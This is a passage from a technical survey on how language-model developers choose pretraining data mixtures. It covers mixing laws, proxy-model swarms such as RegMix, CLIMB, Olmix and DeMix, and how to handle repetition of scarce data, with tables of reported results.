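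The results were much worse with short runs. When the fitting runs were limited to a combined total of half as many steps as one full run, the mixture from the exponential law reached a perplexity of 37.7 on the seven domains, compared with 26.4 for equal shares. The researchers applied the best mixture for short runs directly to the long run, without the extrapolation over training steps that Ye and colleagues recommend. The result is therefore evidence against skipping that extrapolation, but it doesn't show how well the full procedure would have done.

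Aioli, the researchers' own method, estimates the A values during the main run. It trains briefly on mixtures dominated by each domain in turn, records how every loss changes, and solves for the A values. It then shifts the shares towards the domains that reduce the losses most. Aioli improved on equal shares by an average of only 0.27 points of perplexity, but it required no extra training runs.

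Equal shares were an unusually strong baseline here because the score gave every domain equal weight. In the simpler, noise-free version of Dai and Zheng's theory, equal shares are best in exactly this case. A team that wants good benchmark results has no obvious default, so a fitted law may be more useful to it than these comparisons suggest.

### What a smooth formula cannot represent

For any single held-out domain, the exponential law predicts the lowest loss from training on one domain alone. This is because its exponent is a weighted sum of the shares, which is lowest when the whole mixture consists of the domain with the lowest t value. The law therefore cannot represent a case in which a mixture of 70% mathematics and 30% academic papers gives a lower loss on mathematics than either alone.

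Ye and colleagues avoid the restriction by treating the validation text as a blend of many hidden domains, usually 30, each with its own exponential law. They fit the weights of these hidden domains along with the other constants. The additive law can predict a lower loss for a training mixture than for any single domain without this step, because if the exponents γ_j are below one, the first few percent of a useful domain lower the loss more than the last few.

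The constants also apply only to the domains and training conditions used to fit them. If a team filters its web pages more strictly, it has to fit the law again because the data in that domain has changed. The law of Shukor and colleagues assumes that each domain's share stays constant during training and that every domain has unlimited fresh text. Other laws include the effect of repeating scarce data.

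A sudden change between two tested mixtures is harder to deal with. Suppose the loss on chemistry problems stays at 3.0 until chemistry makes up 2% of the training text, then drops to 1.5. A team with runs at 0% and 5% might fit the curve 1.5 + 1.5 × exp(−60p), which is within 0.1 of the true loss at both points. At 1%, the curve predicts a loss of 2.32, nearly halfway to 1.5, but the true loss is still 3.0. Only runs close to 2% would reveal the mistake.

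Even then, the change might not be visible in the average loss for a whole domain. If chemistry problems make up 0.1% of the held-out text, a drop of 1.5 in their loss lowers the average by only 0.0015, about a third of a 0.2% error on a loss of 2.2. A mixing law could therefore be as accurate as BiMix was in its easiest test and still miss the change. Dai and Zheng's theory suggests that this may be common. In their simpler model, each skill gets either all the room it needs or none, and the total loss is smooth only because it adds up the losses on a very large number of skills.

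## Searching for a mixture with many small runs

A mixing law is only one way to predict the result of an untried mixture. A team that just wants a good mixture can train a swarm of small models on different mixtures, fit any regression that predicts well enough, and search for the mixture with the best predicted result.

### RegMix

Liu and colleagues established this procedure with RegMix, relying on the assumption that mixtures keep their order at every scale.

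They drew 512 random mixtures of 17 Pile domains from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that sum to one. They centred it on the *natural shares*, meaning each domain's share of the available tokens, so that a large run using one of these mixtures would rarely need more tokens from a scarce domain than were available. They also varied how far the mixtures spread from this centre, so some used only a few domains and others used nearly all of them.

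RegMix trained a tiny model on each mixture for 1 billion tokens and recorded its loss on Pile-CC, the part of the Pile made up of general web pages. It used Pile-CC because, among 1-billion-parameter models, loss on that text correlated more strongly with benchmark scores than loss on any other domain, including Wikipedia.

The researchers compared two regressions. The linear one gives each domain a fixed effect, so adding code always changes the predicted loss at the same rate. The other, LightGBM, uses *boosted trees*, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree splits mixtures by criteria such as whether code makes up more than 5%, so the model can represent domains that help only in combination. For 1-billion-parameter models trained on 64 new mixtures, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was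 0.88 with the linear regression and 0.97 with boosted trees.

Predicting the losses of a million candidate mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. Liu and colleagues averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted losses, so the result depended less on any single prediction. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens of this average mixture and compared it with models trained on other mixtures.

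| Mixture | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The Pile's default shares | 45.1 |
| DoReMi's shares | 46.8 |
| Web pages only | 46.8 |
| RegMix | 47.3 |

On the 13 benchmarks also used for the 64 random mixtures, the RegMix model averaged 49.0, while the best of the 64 averaged 47.9. The search therefore found a better mixture than trying 64 at random at full size would have. But training on web pages alone came within half a point of RegMix and required no search. DoReMi may have been at a disadvantage because its shares came from a version of the Pile with five more domains.

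With a fixed budget for proxy models, training more models worked better than training each one longer. Using 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each ranked mixtures more accurately than using 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each, and training each model beyond about 0.25 billion tokens added little.

The correlation of 0.97 makes the final choice look more reliable than it is. Random mixtures can differ greatly, so their losses are far apart and easy to rank. The final choice is among the best mixtures, whose losses are much closer together and therefore harder to rank.

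### Searching in rounds

A random swarm uses many of its runs on mixtures that are far from the best. *CLIMB* (Diao, Yang et al., 2025) instead spread 112 proxy runs over three rounds. The first round tested 64 random mixtures, and a boosted-tree regression was fitted to the results. The second tested 32 mixtures drawn from those with the best predictions, and the regression was refitted to all 96 results. A last round of 16 runs narrowed the search again. This concentrates the measurements around promising mixtures, where the regression has to be most accurate.

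The researchers also created the domains automatically. They used a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar documents into 1,000 clusters. They then dropped the low-quality clusters and merged the remaining 240 into 21 domains. A team can therefore search for a mixture even if its web pages have no topic labels.

With 1-billion-parameter models, CLIMB's mixture averaged 60.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for RegMix, 59.2% for DoReMi and 57.9% for a random mixture. Doubling the number of proxy runs raised the score to 61.1%. Splitting the original budget over two or four rounds gave about 60.1%, but the 0.3-point drop from 60.4% could easily be chance.

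All these models, including the proxies, had already trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the experiments covered only the next 40 billion, so the comparison shows which mixture works best late in training. When Diao and colleagues searched for a mixture to train a model from scratch, they found one with more even shares of each domain. They suggest that a new model needs a wider range of text and that later training can concentrate on a few important domains.

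### Choosing the swarm and the regression

Earlier methods used between 4 and 512 mixtures, and their developers each recommended a different regression. Chen and colleagues compared these choices while developing Olmix for Olmo 3. They used 30-million-parameter proxies and the same 24 web topics and 52 tasks as their test of proxy sizes. To judge each version of the method, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 100 billion tokens on the mixture that version produced, then measured the model's average bits per byte.

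The regression they prefer is the exponential law from the previous section, which they call *log-linear*. They leave out the factor k_i because the shares sum to one, so adding the same number to every t_ij has the same effect as including it. With m domains, each task has m + 1 constants, so fitting them requires at least m + 1 proxy runs.

The researchers tried one to five times this minimum number of runs with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains. In all four cases, the results improved at about the same rate and barely improved beyond three times the minimum, so they recommend at least 3(m + 1) runs. This number grows only linearly with the number of domains because the formula has no separate constants for pairs of domains. With 24 domains, a regression with a constant for every domain and every pair would have 300 constants.

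A team can use this rule only to judge when more runs stop improving this particular method, because the researchers measured each mixture against the best one in the same set of experiments. A different regression might still find a better mixture.

The best way to sample mixtures depended on the domains. For web topics, *sparse* mixtures, in which the researchers set every share below 5% to zero, worked better. For whole sources, such as code, academic papers and Wikipedia, including every source in every run worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because some web topics, such as adult content, are best left out, while developers have already selected the sources for their usefulness.

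They also tried different centres for the random mixtures. The final score was 0.765 bits per byte (lower is better) when the mixtures were centred on the natural shares, 0.763 when centred on the best mixture from an earlier swarm, and 0.797 when centred on a deliberately bad mixture. Centring on the earlier swarm's best mixture resembles an extra round of CLIMB, and it gained almost nothing, though the log-linear formula may depend less on nearby measurements than boosted trees do.

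The number of runs largely determined which regression predicted held-out mixtures best. A power law adapted from BiMix was best with only 25 runs, and the log-linear formula was best with 75 or more. Boosted trees needed more than the 118 runs available in this test because they have to learn the shape of the curve from the data, while the log-linear formula already has a suitable shape. RegMix had 512 runs for 17 domains, which may explain why boosted trees worked so well there. Chen and colleagues also noticed that RegMix's code used the same mixtures to decide when to stop adding trees and to measure accuracy, which inflates the measured accuracy.

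With 128 runs, the log-linear formula also led to the best 1-billion-parameter model, at 0.765 bits per byte. The model from the adapted BiMix law was close behind at 0.768.

The researchers got better results by fitting a separate formula to each task and averaging the predictions than by fitting one formula to the average score, which gave 0.774. The code and web example from the previous section, where the average loss was lowest at 26% code, helps explain why. A single exponential can only rise or only fall as the share of code goes from 0% to 100%, so its lowest point is always at one of those extremes. The sum of a falling exponential for code and a rising one for web pages can have its lowest point in between.

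### Limiting repetition

The regression can recommend more text from a domain than the team has. The proxy runs are too short to reveal the harm from repetition, so Chen and colleagues add a limit to the search:

p_j ≤ k × N_j / R

Domain j can make up at most kN_j / R of the mixture, where N_j is the number of tokens available in the domain, R is the length of the target run in tokens, and k is the largest number of passes the team will accept. Olmo 3's pool held about 140 billion tokens of code. With a training set of 5.93 trillion tokens and a limit of four passes, code could make up at most 4 × 0.14 / 5.93 ≈ 9.4% of the mixture.

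The limit worked best when the researchers applied it only to the final search.

| Where the limit of four passes applied | Most passes over any domain | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm only | 5 | 0.775 |
| Final search only | 4 | 0.765 |
| Both | 4 | 0.786 |

Mixtures that break the limit are still useful in the swarm, even though the target model will never train on them. A run with a very large share of a scarce domain shows that domain's effect clearly.

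The choice of k can change the mixture a lot. As the researchers raised the limit from two passes and eventually removed it, the share of web pages about software development kept growing and the share about literature shrank. Under the tighter limits, literature had a larger share partly because more useful domains had too little data.

### Why the exact optimum did worse

With the log-linear formula, a standard solver can find the exact mixture with the lowest predicted average. Chen and colleagues compared this mixture with ones that they had deliberately kept closer to the natural shares by minimising

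average predicted score + λ × Σ_j p_j ln(p_j / q_j)

where q_j is the natural share of domain j. The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far two sets of shares are apart. It is zero when the mixture equals the natural shares, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids moving away from them.

If the natural shares are 10% code and 90% web pages, a mixture with 35% code has a divergence of 0.227. With λ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.011, so the search prefers this mixture to the natural one only if its predicted score is more than 0.011 lower. For a mixture with 70% code, the penalty is 0.052.

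The exact optimum had the best predicted score, but λ = 0.05 produced a better 1-billion-parameter model. This happened because the search favours mixtures whose predicted scores are better than their true scores. Suppose 1,000 mixtures all have a true score of 0.770, and the prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.010. The lowest prediction will typically be about 0.738, although that mixture is no better than the others.

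Large errors are also more likely far from the natural shares, because the swarm has few runs there. The penalty makes the search ignore small predicted gains in these regions. It also offers some protection if the best mixture changes with model size, since even a perfect regression would only find the best mixture for a 30-million-parameter model.

The penalty doesn't always help. With the power law adapted from BiMix, λ = 0.05 worsened the resulting model's score from 0.777 to 0.790 bits per byte. The score also got worse with a second power law, from a method called AutoScale. A team that changes the regression should therefore test the penalty again. The natural shares also reflect only how much text of each kind exists, so they may be a poor starting point when the most useful text is scarce.

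### The cost of the search

With 24 domains, the recommended minimum is 3 × 25 = 75 proxy runs. The 6ND estimate gives:

| Training | Compute (operations) | The swarm's compute as a share of this |
|---|---|---|
| One 30M proxy on 3 billion tokens | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 7,500% |
| Swarm of 75 proxies | 4.05 × 10¹⁹ | 100% |
| One 1B model on 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 6.75% |
| One 7B model on 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.1% |

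Checking the chosen mixture with a single 1-billion-parameter model therefore takes nearly 15 times as much compute as a swarm. The whole search still takes little compute compared with training a 7-billion-parameter target model, so even a small improvement in the mixture would justify it.

RegMix's swarm of 512 runs takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, counting all 14.5 million parameters in each model. That is slightly more compute than the Olmix swarm and about 30% of one of RegMix's 1-billion-parameter runs. Liu and colleagues' estimate of about 2% leaves out the vocabulary table, which accounts for most of the compute in a tiny model.

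### Reusing a mixture when the domains change

Developers keep changing their datasets while they prepare for a large run, and a new domain can alter the best shares of all the others. Repeating the whole search after every change requires many runs. Chen and colleagues reduce the number by keeping the unchanged domains in the same proportions to each other and treating them as a single domain.

In one example, a team has chosen shares of 25%, 25% and 50% for three domains and then adds a fourth. The team treats the old mixture as a single domain, so it searches over two domains instead of four. If the best result is 40% old mixture and 60% new domain, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

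The researchers tested this on a sequence of five changes like those made during the development of Olmo. They began with 24 web topics, then added 15 programming languages, followed by six other sources, including academic papers and Wikipedia. Next they reformatted one source, removed another and split a collection of scientific PDFs into topics, which left 64 domains. The table shows the total number of proxy runs and the improvement in bits per byte over the natural shares, measured with 1-billion-parameter models.

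| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Full search after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Smaller full search after every change | 216–272 | 10.8% |
| Reuse old runs where possible | 268 | 11.4% |
| Reuse the old proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse most of the old proportions | 272 | 12.0% |

Reusing the proportions took 74% fewer runs than the full search and kept 95% of the improvement. It also did better than a full search with a similar number of runs, because a search over fewer domains needs fewer measurements. A model trained on the best reused mixture took about 20,000 steps to match the final result of a model trained on the natural shares for 61,000 steps.

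The method works less well if a new domain changes the best proportions among the old ones. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting loss of performance, assuming that the log-linear formula is exact and that each search finds the true optimum:

loss from reuse ≤ C × κ × distance between the old and new best proportions

C is a constant, and κ measures *coupling*, which is high when the old and new domains affect the same tasks. When the researchers added the programming languages, the best share of web pages about software development changed sharply, while the proportions among the other web topics hardly changed. Including that topic in the new search removed much of the coupling and improved the result, which is in the last row of the table. But the researchers chose the topic by judgement and have no general way to identify which domains a team needs to search again.

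### Planning the mixtures

Other researchers have kept the three steps but replaced one part of the procedure. Mao and Du replace random sampling with a method from industrial statistics, in which an experimenter chooses the combinations of ingredients that will reveal the most. They reanalysed RegMix's 512 runs with the formula

loss = Σ_i β_i p_i + Σ_(i<j) β_ij p_i p_j

The first part is a weighted average of the domains' separate effects. The second part adds an effect for every pair of domains, and a negative β_ij means domains i and j work better together than their separate effects suggest. The formula has 153 constants for 17 domains, and the researchers used a penalty that set 73 of them to zero.

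The four strongest pair effects involved general web pages, combined with arXiv papers, biomedical papers, court documents or code. For web pages and arXiv, β_ij was −2.62, so an even split lowers the predicted loss by 2.62 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66 compared with the average of the two separate effects. Academic papers looked unhelpful on their own but became useful alongside web pages. The formula ranked 94% of pairs of 1-billion-parameter models correctly, about the same as boosted trees.

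The best mixtures for fitting this formula have most shares at 0%, 50% or 100%. In simulations, a plan using such mixtures matched the ranking accuracy of RegMix's swarm with about 25% fewer runs. But Mao and Du generated the simulated losses from their own fitted formula, so this result depends on the formula being right, and they have not yet trained a swarm on the planned mixtures. Because the plan includes few shares between 0% and 50%, it would also probably miss a sudden change like the one in the chemistry example.

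### Using the whole loss curve

RegMix uses only the final loss of each proxy. *RegMix-D* also uses the losses recorded during each proxy's training, and plans a mixture that changes during training. Its regression takes the current step, the current loss and a mixture, and predicts the loss at the next measurement. A team can use these predictions to plan all the changes before the target run, or to choose each new mixture during the run based on the target model's actual loss.

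In tests with the Pile and a 1-billion-parameter target model, the mixture changed five times. With 128 proxies, the planned schedule averaged 47.9% on 13 benchmarks, and adjusting it during the run raised the average to 48.2%. RegMix scored 47.4% with 512 proxies. All 26 versions tested beat RegMix, so the gain is less likely to have come from a lucky setting.

Each proxy used a single mixture from start to finish, though, so the regression had no data from runs in which the mixture changed. Using it requires assuming that only the current step and loss matter, whatever text the model trained on earlier. The experiments also optimized only for low loss on web pages, so they don't show whether the method can balance several goals.

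### Merging models instead of training proxies

In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the swarm with *merged models*, whose parameters are weighted averages of other models' parameters. Their method, DeMix, starts from a base model trained on general text. They made seven copies of it and trained each one further on a different dataset, mixed half and half with general text. To imitate a mixture with 30% code, they gave the copy trained on code a weight of 30% in the average. They could then test each new mixture without further training.

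This works if further training changes the parameters so little that the effects of different datasets roughly add up. If Δ_i is the change that dataset i causes in the base model's parameters, a model trained on a mixture of the datasets in proportions p_i should be close to the base model plus Σ_i p_i Δ_i. The general text helps keep the copies compatible. Without it, the average rank correlation with models trained on real mixtures fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

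Li and colleagues argue that tiny proxies fail on mathematics and code because they are too poorly trained to learn difficult skills. To test merged models as an alternative, they trained 96 reference models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures for 50 billion tokens each. They then compared the ranking of these models' scores with the rankings predicted by merged models and by ordinary proxies of the same size that were trained for less time. The table shows the rank correlations.

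| Proxies | Total training tokens | General tasks | Code | Mathematics | Mathematics, best quarter of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2 billion tokens each | 224 billion | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.20 |
| Trained on 12 billion tokens each | 1,344 billion | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Merged | 210 billion | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Merged models were about as accurate overall as the longer-trained proxies and needed less than a sixth of the training tokens. But the results only partly support the argument about tiny proxies. The shortest runs did worst on general tasks. On mathematics, even these runs ranked mixtures well overall and failed only among the best quarter, from which the final mixture would be chosen. That quarter contains just 24 models, so the correlation is imprecise.

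Every proxy in the experiment also had 1.7 billion parameters, so only the length of training varied. The experiment scored models on whether they solved problems, whereas Olmix measures the probability that a model assigns to written solutions. Neither study shows whether a mixture that makes those solutions more probable for a 30-million-parameter model also helps a large model solve more problems.

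Li and colleagues trained a model on each method's chosen mixture and ranked it against the 96 reference models. With 224 merged proxies, DeMix had an average rank of 24 across general tasks, code and mathematics. CLIMB and RegMix ranked about 28th with twice as many training tokens, and a mixture with equal shares ranked 37th. When they doubled the number of merged proxies to 448, DeMix also fell to about 28th, so its lead over the other methods is uncertain.

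DeMix also takes much more compute than a swarm of very small models. Training the seven copies took about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 53 times as many as the 75-run Olmix swarm, not counting the base model.

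## Matching how often scarce data is repeated

A short proxy run can give the wrong answer about scarce data even if its model is the right size and well tuned. The *repetition count* is the number of passes that a run makes over a dataset:

r = p × D / U

Here p is the dataset's share of the run's D training tokens, and U is the number of tokens in the dataset. If p stays fixed, a run 16 times longer makes 16 times as many passes over the dataset.

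Suppose a team has 120 million tokens of encyclopedia text and is considering a 20% share in a run of 10 billion tokens.

| Run | Training tokens | Encyclopedia tokens available | Encyclopedia tokens used | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 billion | 120 million | 2 billion | 16.7 |
| Short run | 625 million | 120 million | 125 million | 1.04 |
| Short run, smaller dataset | 625 million | 7.5 million | 125 million | 16.7 |

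In the ordinary short run, nearly all the encyclopedia text is new to the model, so a high share of it tends to look good. The target run would go over the same text almost 17 times. Cutting the dataset to a sixteenth of its size makes the short run repeat the text about as often as the target run does. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on the large language model of that name, describes this method. In the paper's tests, low-quality data did much worse after more than two passes, while high-quality data remained useful for up to four.

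### What a repeated token is worth

The common rule that four passes over the same data are nearly as good as new data comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). They trained about 400 models and always repeated the whole dataset. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Olmix also caps repetition at four passes.

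Their formula converts repeated tokens into an equivalent amount of new data:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/15)))

Training for four passes over a dataset is equivalent to training once on about 3.7 times as much data without repetition. For 16 passes, the multiple is about 10.5, and it never exceeds 16 however many passes a run makes.

According to this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice they can raise the loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore treat every token as new and add a penalty for repetition. The simplest version is

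L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + P × (r − 1) × N / U

The penalty grows with the number of passes and the model's size, and shrinks as the dataset gets larger. The researchers tested a more flexible formula by training the models that it and other formulas recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. The more flexible formula recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave a perplexity of 17.7.

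The size of the penalty depends on the training settings. Raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut P by about 70%. A proxy with much weaker weight decay than the target could therefore make repetition look more harmful than it will be for the target.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters and worked out how much new data would have given the same loss as each run on repeated data. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. Model size made little difference to these thresholds.

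They also compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on new data. The extra loss from repetition depended almost entirely on (r − 1) × N / U, the quantity in the penalty above. Loss was also up to 0.46 bits per byte higher when a run went over one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next than when it spread the same repeats out.

### Matching the count in a short run

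Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested whether matching the repetition count leads to better mixtures. They mixed web pages from FineWeb with a scarce source, either WikiText (117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles) or biomedical abstracts from PubMed (120 million tokens). The models had 30 million, 124 million, 345 million, 757 million and 1.17 billion parameters. Target runs used about 3.8 billion tokens, and proxy runs used models of the same size as the target but trained them for one-sixteenth to one-half as long. At each training length, they varied the scarce source's share in steps of five percentage points and picked the share with the lowest loss on held-out text from that source.

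The table shows the best share of WikiText for the 1.17-billion-parameter model.

| Training tokens | Best share with all of WikiText | Best share with WikiText cut to match |
|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (target) | 15% | 15% |

Training only on WikiText takes two passes over it in the shortest ordinary runs but would take 32 in the target run, where the best mixture takes about five. Those short runs therefore misestimated the best web share by 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the matched runs. With PubMed, the errors were 0.70 and 0.15.

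An error of 0.10 is still substantial for a source whose best share is 15%. Choosing the share from the matched runs would give the target run only a third as much WikiText as it needed, or 1.6 passes instead of 4.8. At target length, even a 10% share gave a significantly higher loss than 15%.

Matching also helped only in the experiments that used the least compute. With more compute, a team can instead run ordinary proxies at several lengths, fit a straight line to the best repetition counts and extend it to the target. The next table gives the error in the web share predicted for WikiText from one, two or four run lengths.

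| Model | One, ordinary | One, matched | Two, ordinary | Two, matched | Four, ordinary | Four, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 124M | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 345M | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 757M | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.17B | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Two lengths give ten comparisons across both sources. If differences smaller than one step of 0.05 count as ties, the ordinary runs did better in four, the matched runs did better in one, and five were ties. For each share tested, one length uses 6% of the target's tokens and two lengths use 19%, so matching saves about two thirds of the compute. Four lengths use 94%, which leaves little reason to run proxies.

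Even the version that uses the least compute needs a lot, because the proxy is as large as the target model. Testing 16 shares, each in a run a sixteenth as long as the target's, takes as much compute as the target run.

Matching did worst with the 30-million-parameter models, which needed about 24 passes over WikiText at target length. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a sixteenth of WikiText, about 7 million tokens, is too little for such models to learn from. But choosing the mixture from the shortest matched runs gave too much web text for every model size and both sources. Another possible reason, based on Chai and Xiong's result, is that the same number of passes does more harm in the proxy than in the target, because cutting the dataset without shrinking the model makes N / U 16 times as large.

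With both scarce sources in the mixture, one matched length was no longer enough. For the 757-million-parameter model, using one length gave 85% web text, but the best mixture was 65% web text and 17.5% of each scarce source. Using two lengths gave the best mixture. The 124-million-parameter model needed four lengths to get close to the best mixture's loss, reaching 2.920 compared with 2.918.

For the three-source mixtures, the researchers compared the matched predictions with mixtures based on the best shares from the two-source experiments. They did not run ordinary proxies on these mixtures. At 757 million parameters, keeping each scarce source's earlier share and filling the rest with web text gave a loss of 2.775, compared with 2.770 for the best mixture. Repeated runs of a larger model differed by up to 0.0085, so this gap could be due to chance. But finding the earlier shares had required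 full-length experiments.

### How the best count changes with model size

Most teams also use proxies with fewer parameters than the target, and the best repetition count can depend on model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied this with scarce datasets of 100 million tokens. The scarce text always made up 80% of the training tokens and web pages the rest, so runs with more repetitions were longer. They tried seven repetition counts from 4 to 48 on biomedical papers and on US court decisions.

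| Model | Best count, biomedical papers | Best count, court decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 35M | 48 | 48 |
| 50M | 32 | 32 |
| 80M | 16 | 24 |
| 200M | 12 | 12 |
| 520M | 8 | 12 |

Using the repetition count that works best for the 80-million-parameter model would raise the 520-million-parameter model's loss by 0.85 nats on biomedical papers and 2.49 nats on court decisions. Nats are the unit for losses based on natural logarithms.

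A separate test used a dataset of mathematics and code. At 50 million parameters, 16 passes were slightly better than 8. At 520 million, 8 passes were better than 16 by 0.52 nats in one set of six paired runs and by 0.51 in another, while using half as many training tokens. A difference of 0.5 nats means the better model typically assigns the right token about 1.65 times as high a probability. Four passes were only 0.07 nats worse than 8.

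The longer training alone did not cause the damage. In a control experiment, 50-million-parameter models all trained on 4 billion tokens. The loss was 0.978 with 32 passes and an 80% share, and 0.748 with either 16 passes and a 40% share or 8 passes and a 20% share. The number of passes and the share changed together, so the control can't separate their effects.

Wang and Kanamori then used models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to choose a shortlist of counts for larger models. At each size, they measured how much worse each count was than the best one. They fitted a straight line to this gap against the logarithm of model size, extended it to the target size, and kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. Before training the 520-million-parameter models, they chose 4, 8 and 12 for biomedical papers and 8, 12 and 16 for court decisions. Both lists included the best of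 the seven counts. Including the small runs, their method would take about 66% less compute than trying all seven at 520 million parameters.

The shortlists also included the best of the seven counts at 200 million parameters. When the researchers later tested more counts, 11 passes were better than 12 for biomedical papers, but by only 0.006 nats. Simply keeping the three best counts from the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss at 520 million parameters by 0.21 and 0.66 nats.

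But the shortlists did no better than much simpler choices. At 520 million parameters, a fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes also contained the best count for both datasets, and each dataset's shortlist contained the best count for the other. The small models gave the right range, but the experiment doesn't show that the fitted lines improve on a sensible guess.

The best number of repetitions doesn't always fall as models grow. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* that it rose slightly when they increased the training tokens and the scarce dataset in proportion to the model. Wang and Kanamori kept the scarce dataset at 100 million tokens, so the number of unique scarce tokens per parameter fell from about three to 0.2 as their models grew. Chai and Xiong reproduced the difference. With a fixed dataset, the best number of repetitions fell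 from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion, but it barely changed when the dataset grew with the model.

This suggests that a team could avoid the problem in Zhou and colleagues' matched runs by shrinking the model, the training length and the scarce dataset by the same factor. For example, a proxy with a tenth of the parameters would train on a tenth of the tokens, using a tenth of the scarce data. The repetition count, the tokens per parameter and N / U would then match the target, and the proxy would take a hundredth of the compute. Li and colleagues recommend much the same procedure, and expect a repetition count that is safe for the proxy to be safe for the larger model too.

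The best number of passes also depends on the text. In their experiments, the lowest loss came after five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. At a fixed share of mathematics, four passes over a smaller dataset were almost as good as one pass over new text, whereas with Wikipedia the loss rose sharply after two passes. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) had already found that many passes harmed models even when the text was as high in quality as Wikipedia, so quality alone is a poor guide to how often text can be repeated.

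The best number of passes was higher for domains with lower loss, with a correlation of −0.94. This may be because predictable text contains less noise for a model to memorise. But the experiments covered only four domains, too few to establish a general rule.

### A mixing law for scarce data

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mixing law that, unlike the earlier ones, accounts for repetition. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed a scarce dataset, such as 50 million tokens of German, with generic web text that never repeated.

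Their law first calculates an effective amount of data:

D_eff = (1 − p) × D + τ × U × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

The first part counts the generic tokens, all of which are new. The second part applies the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues to the scarce dataset only, with a fitted constant r₁ in place of 15. The constant τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a generic one. The loss on the scarce domain is then

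L = E + C / N^β + B × N^δ / D_eff^α + γ × p

The term with C represents the benefit of a larger model. The factor N^δ makes a shortage of effective data hurt larger models more, and γ × p penalizes giving the scarce domain a larger share. A team can then search for the best share as with other mixing laws, but for its own dataset size.

The best count in these experiments reached 15 to 20 passes. This is compatible with the four-pass rule, which describes how long repeated text remains nearly as good as the same amount of new text. The higher figure is the number of passes that gives the lowest loss when no more scarce text is available. A fifteenth pass can still lower the loss even if it helps much less than new German text would. Muennighoff and colleagues also found worthwhile gains up to about 16 passes.

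The amount of fresh text also differs. The four-pass experiments repeated the whole dataset. With 50 million tokens of German available, a 539-million-parameter model did best when German made up only 1.9% of its training data. In a run of 54 billion tokens, that is about 20 passes over the German text, while the other 98% of the data is new. Sedova and colleagues argue that the steady supply of generic text delays overfitting. Wang and Kanamori's models had only 20% generic text, which may be one reason why their best repetition counts at 520 million parameters were lower.

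The law predicts better within one model size than across sizes. When fitted to the first half of training, it predicted the second half with an R² of 0.95 for German and 0.88 for mathematics, compared with 0.78 on both for a law that doesn't account for repetition. When fitted to smaller models, it predicted the largest with an R² of only 0.65 for German and 0.73 for mathematics, compared with 0.59 and 0.71 for the law without repetition. The R² values are weighted toward runs with many passes and a large share of scarce text.

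They also measured how much training a team would waste by following each law's recommended share. If the recommended mixture needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that the best mixture reaches after 7 billion, the waste is 30%. The median waste was 88% for the law that ignores repetition and 26% for the new law. The new law's mean was 34%, so its recommendations were still often well short of the best.

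For mixtures with two scarce domains, Sedova and colleagues used the law to choose a separate number of passes for each. At 101 million parameters, this gave 35 passes over Wikipedia and 17 over a set of scientific papers. The resulting mixture did better than any they had tried with shares proportional to dataset size. The counts did not have to be exact, since a wide range of them gave a loss at least as low as the best achievable with 10% less compute. The 0.5-nat gap between 8 and 16 passes at 520 million parameters suggests that larger models may need more precise counts.

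## Deciding how strictly to filter

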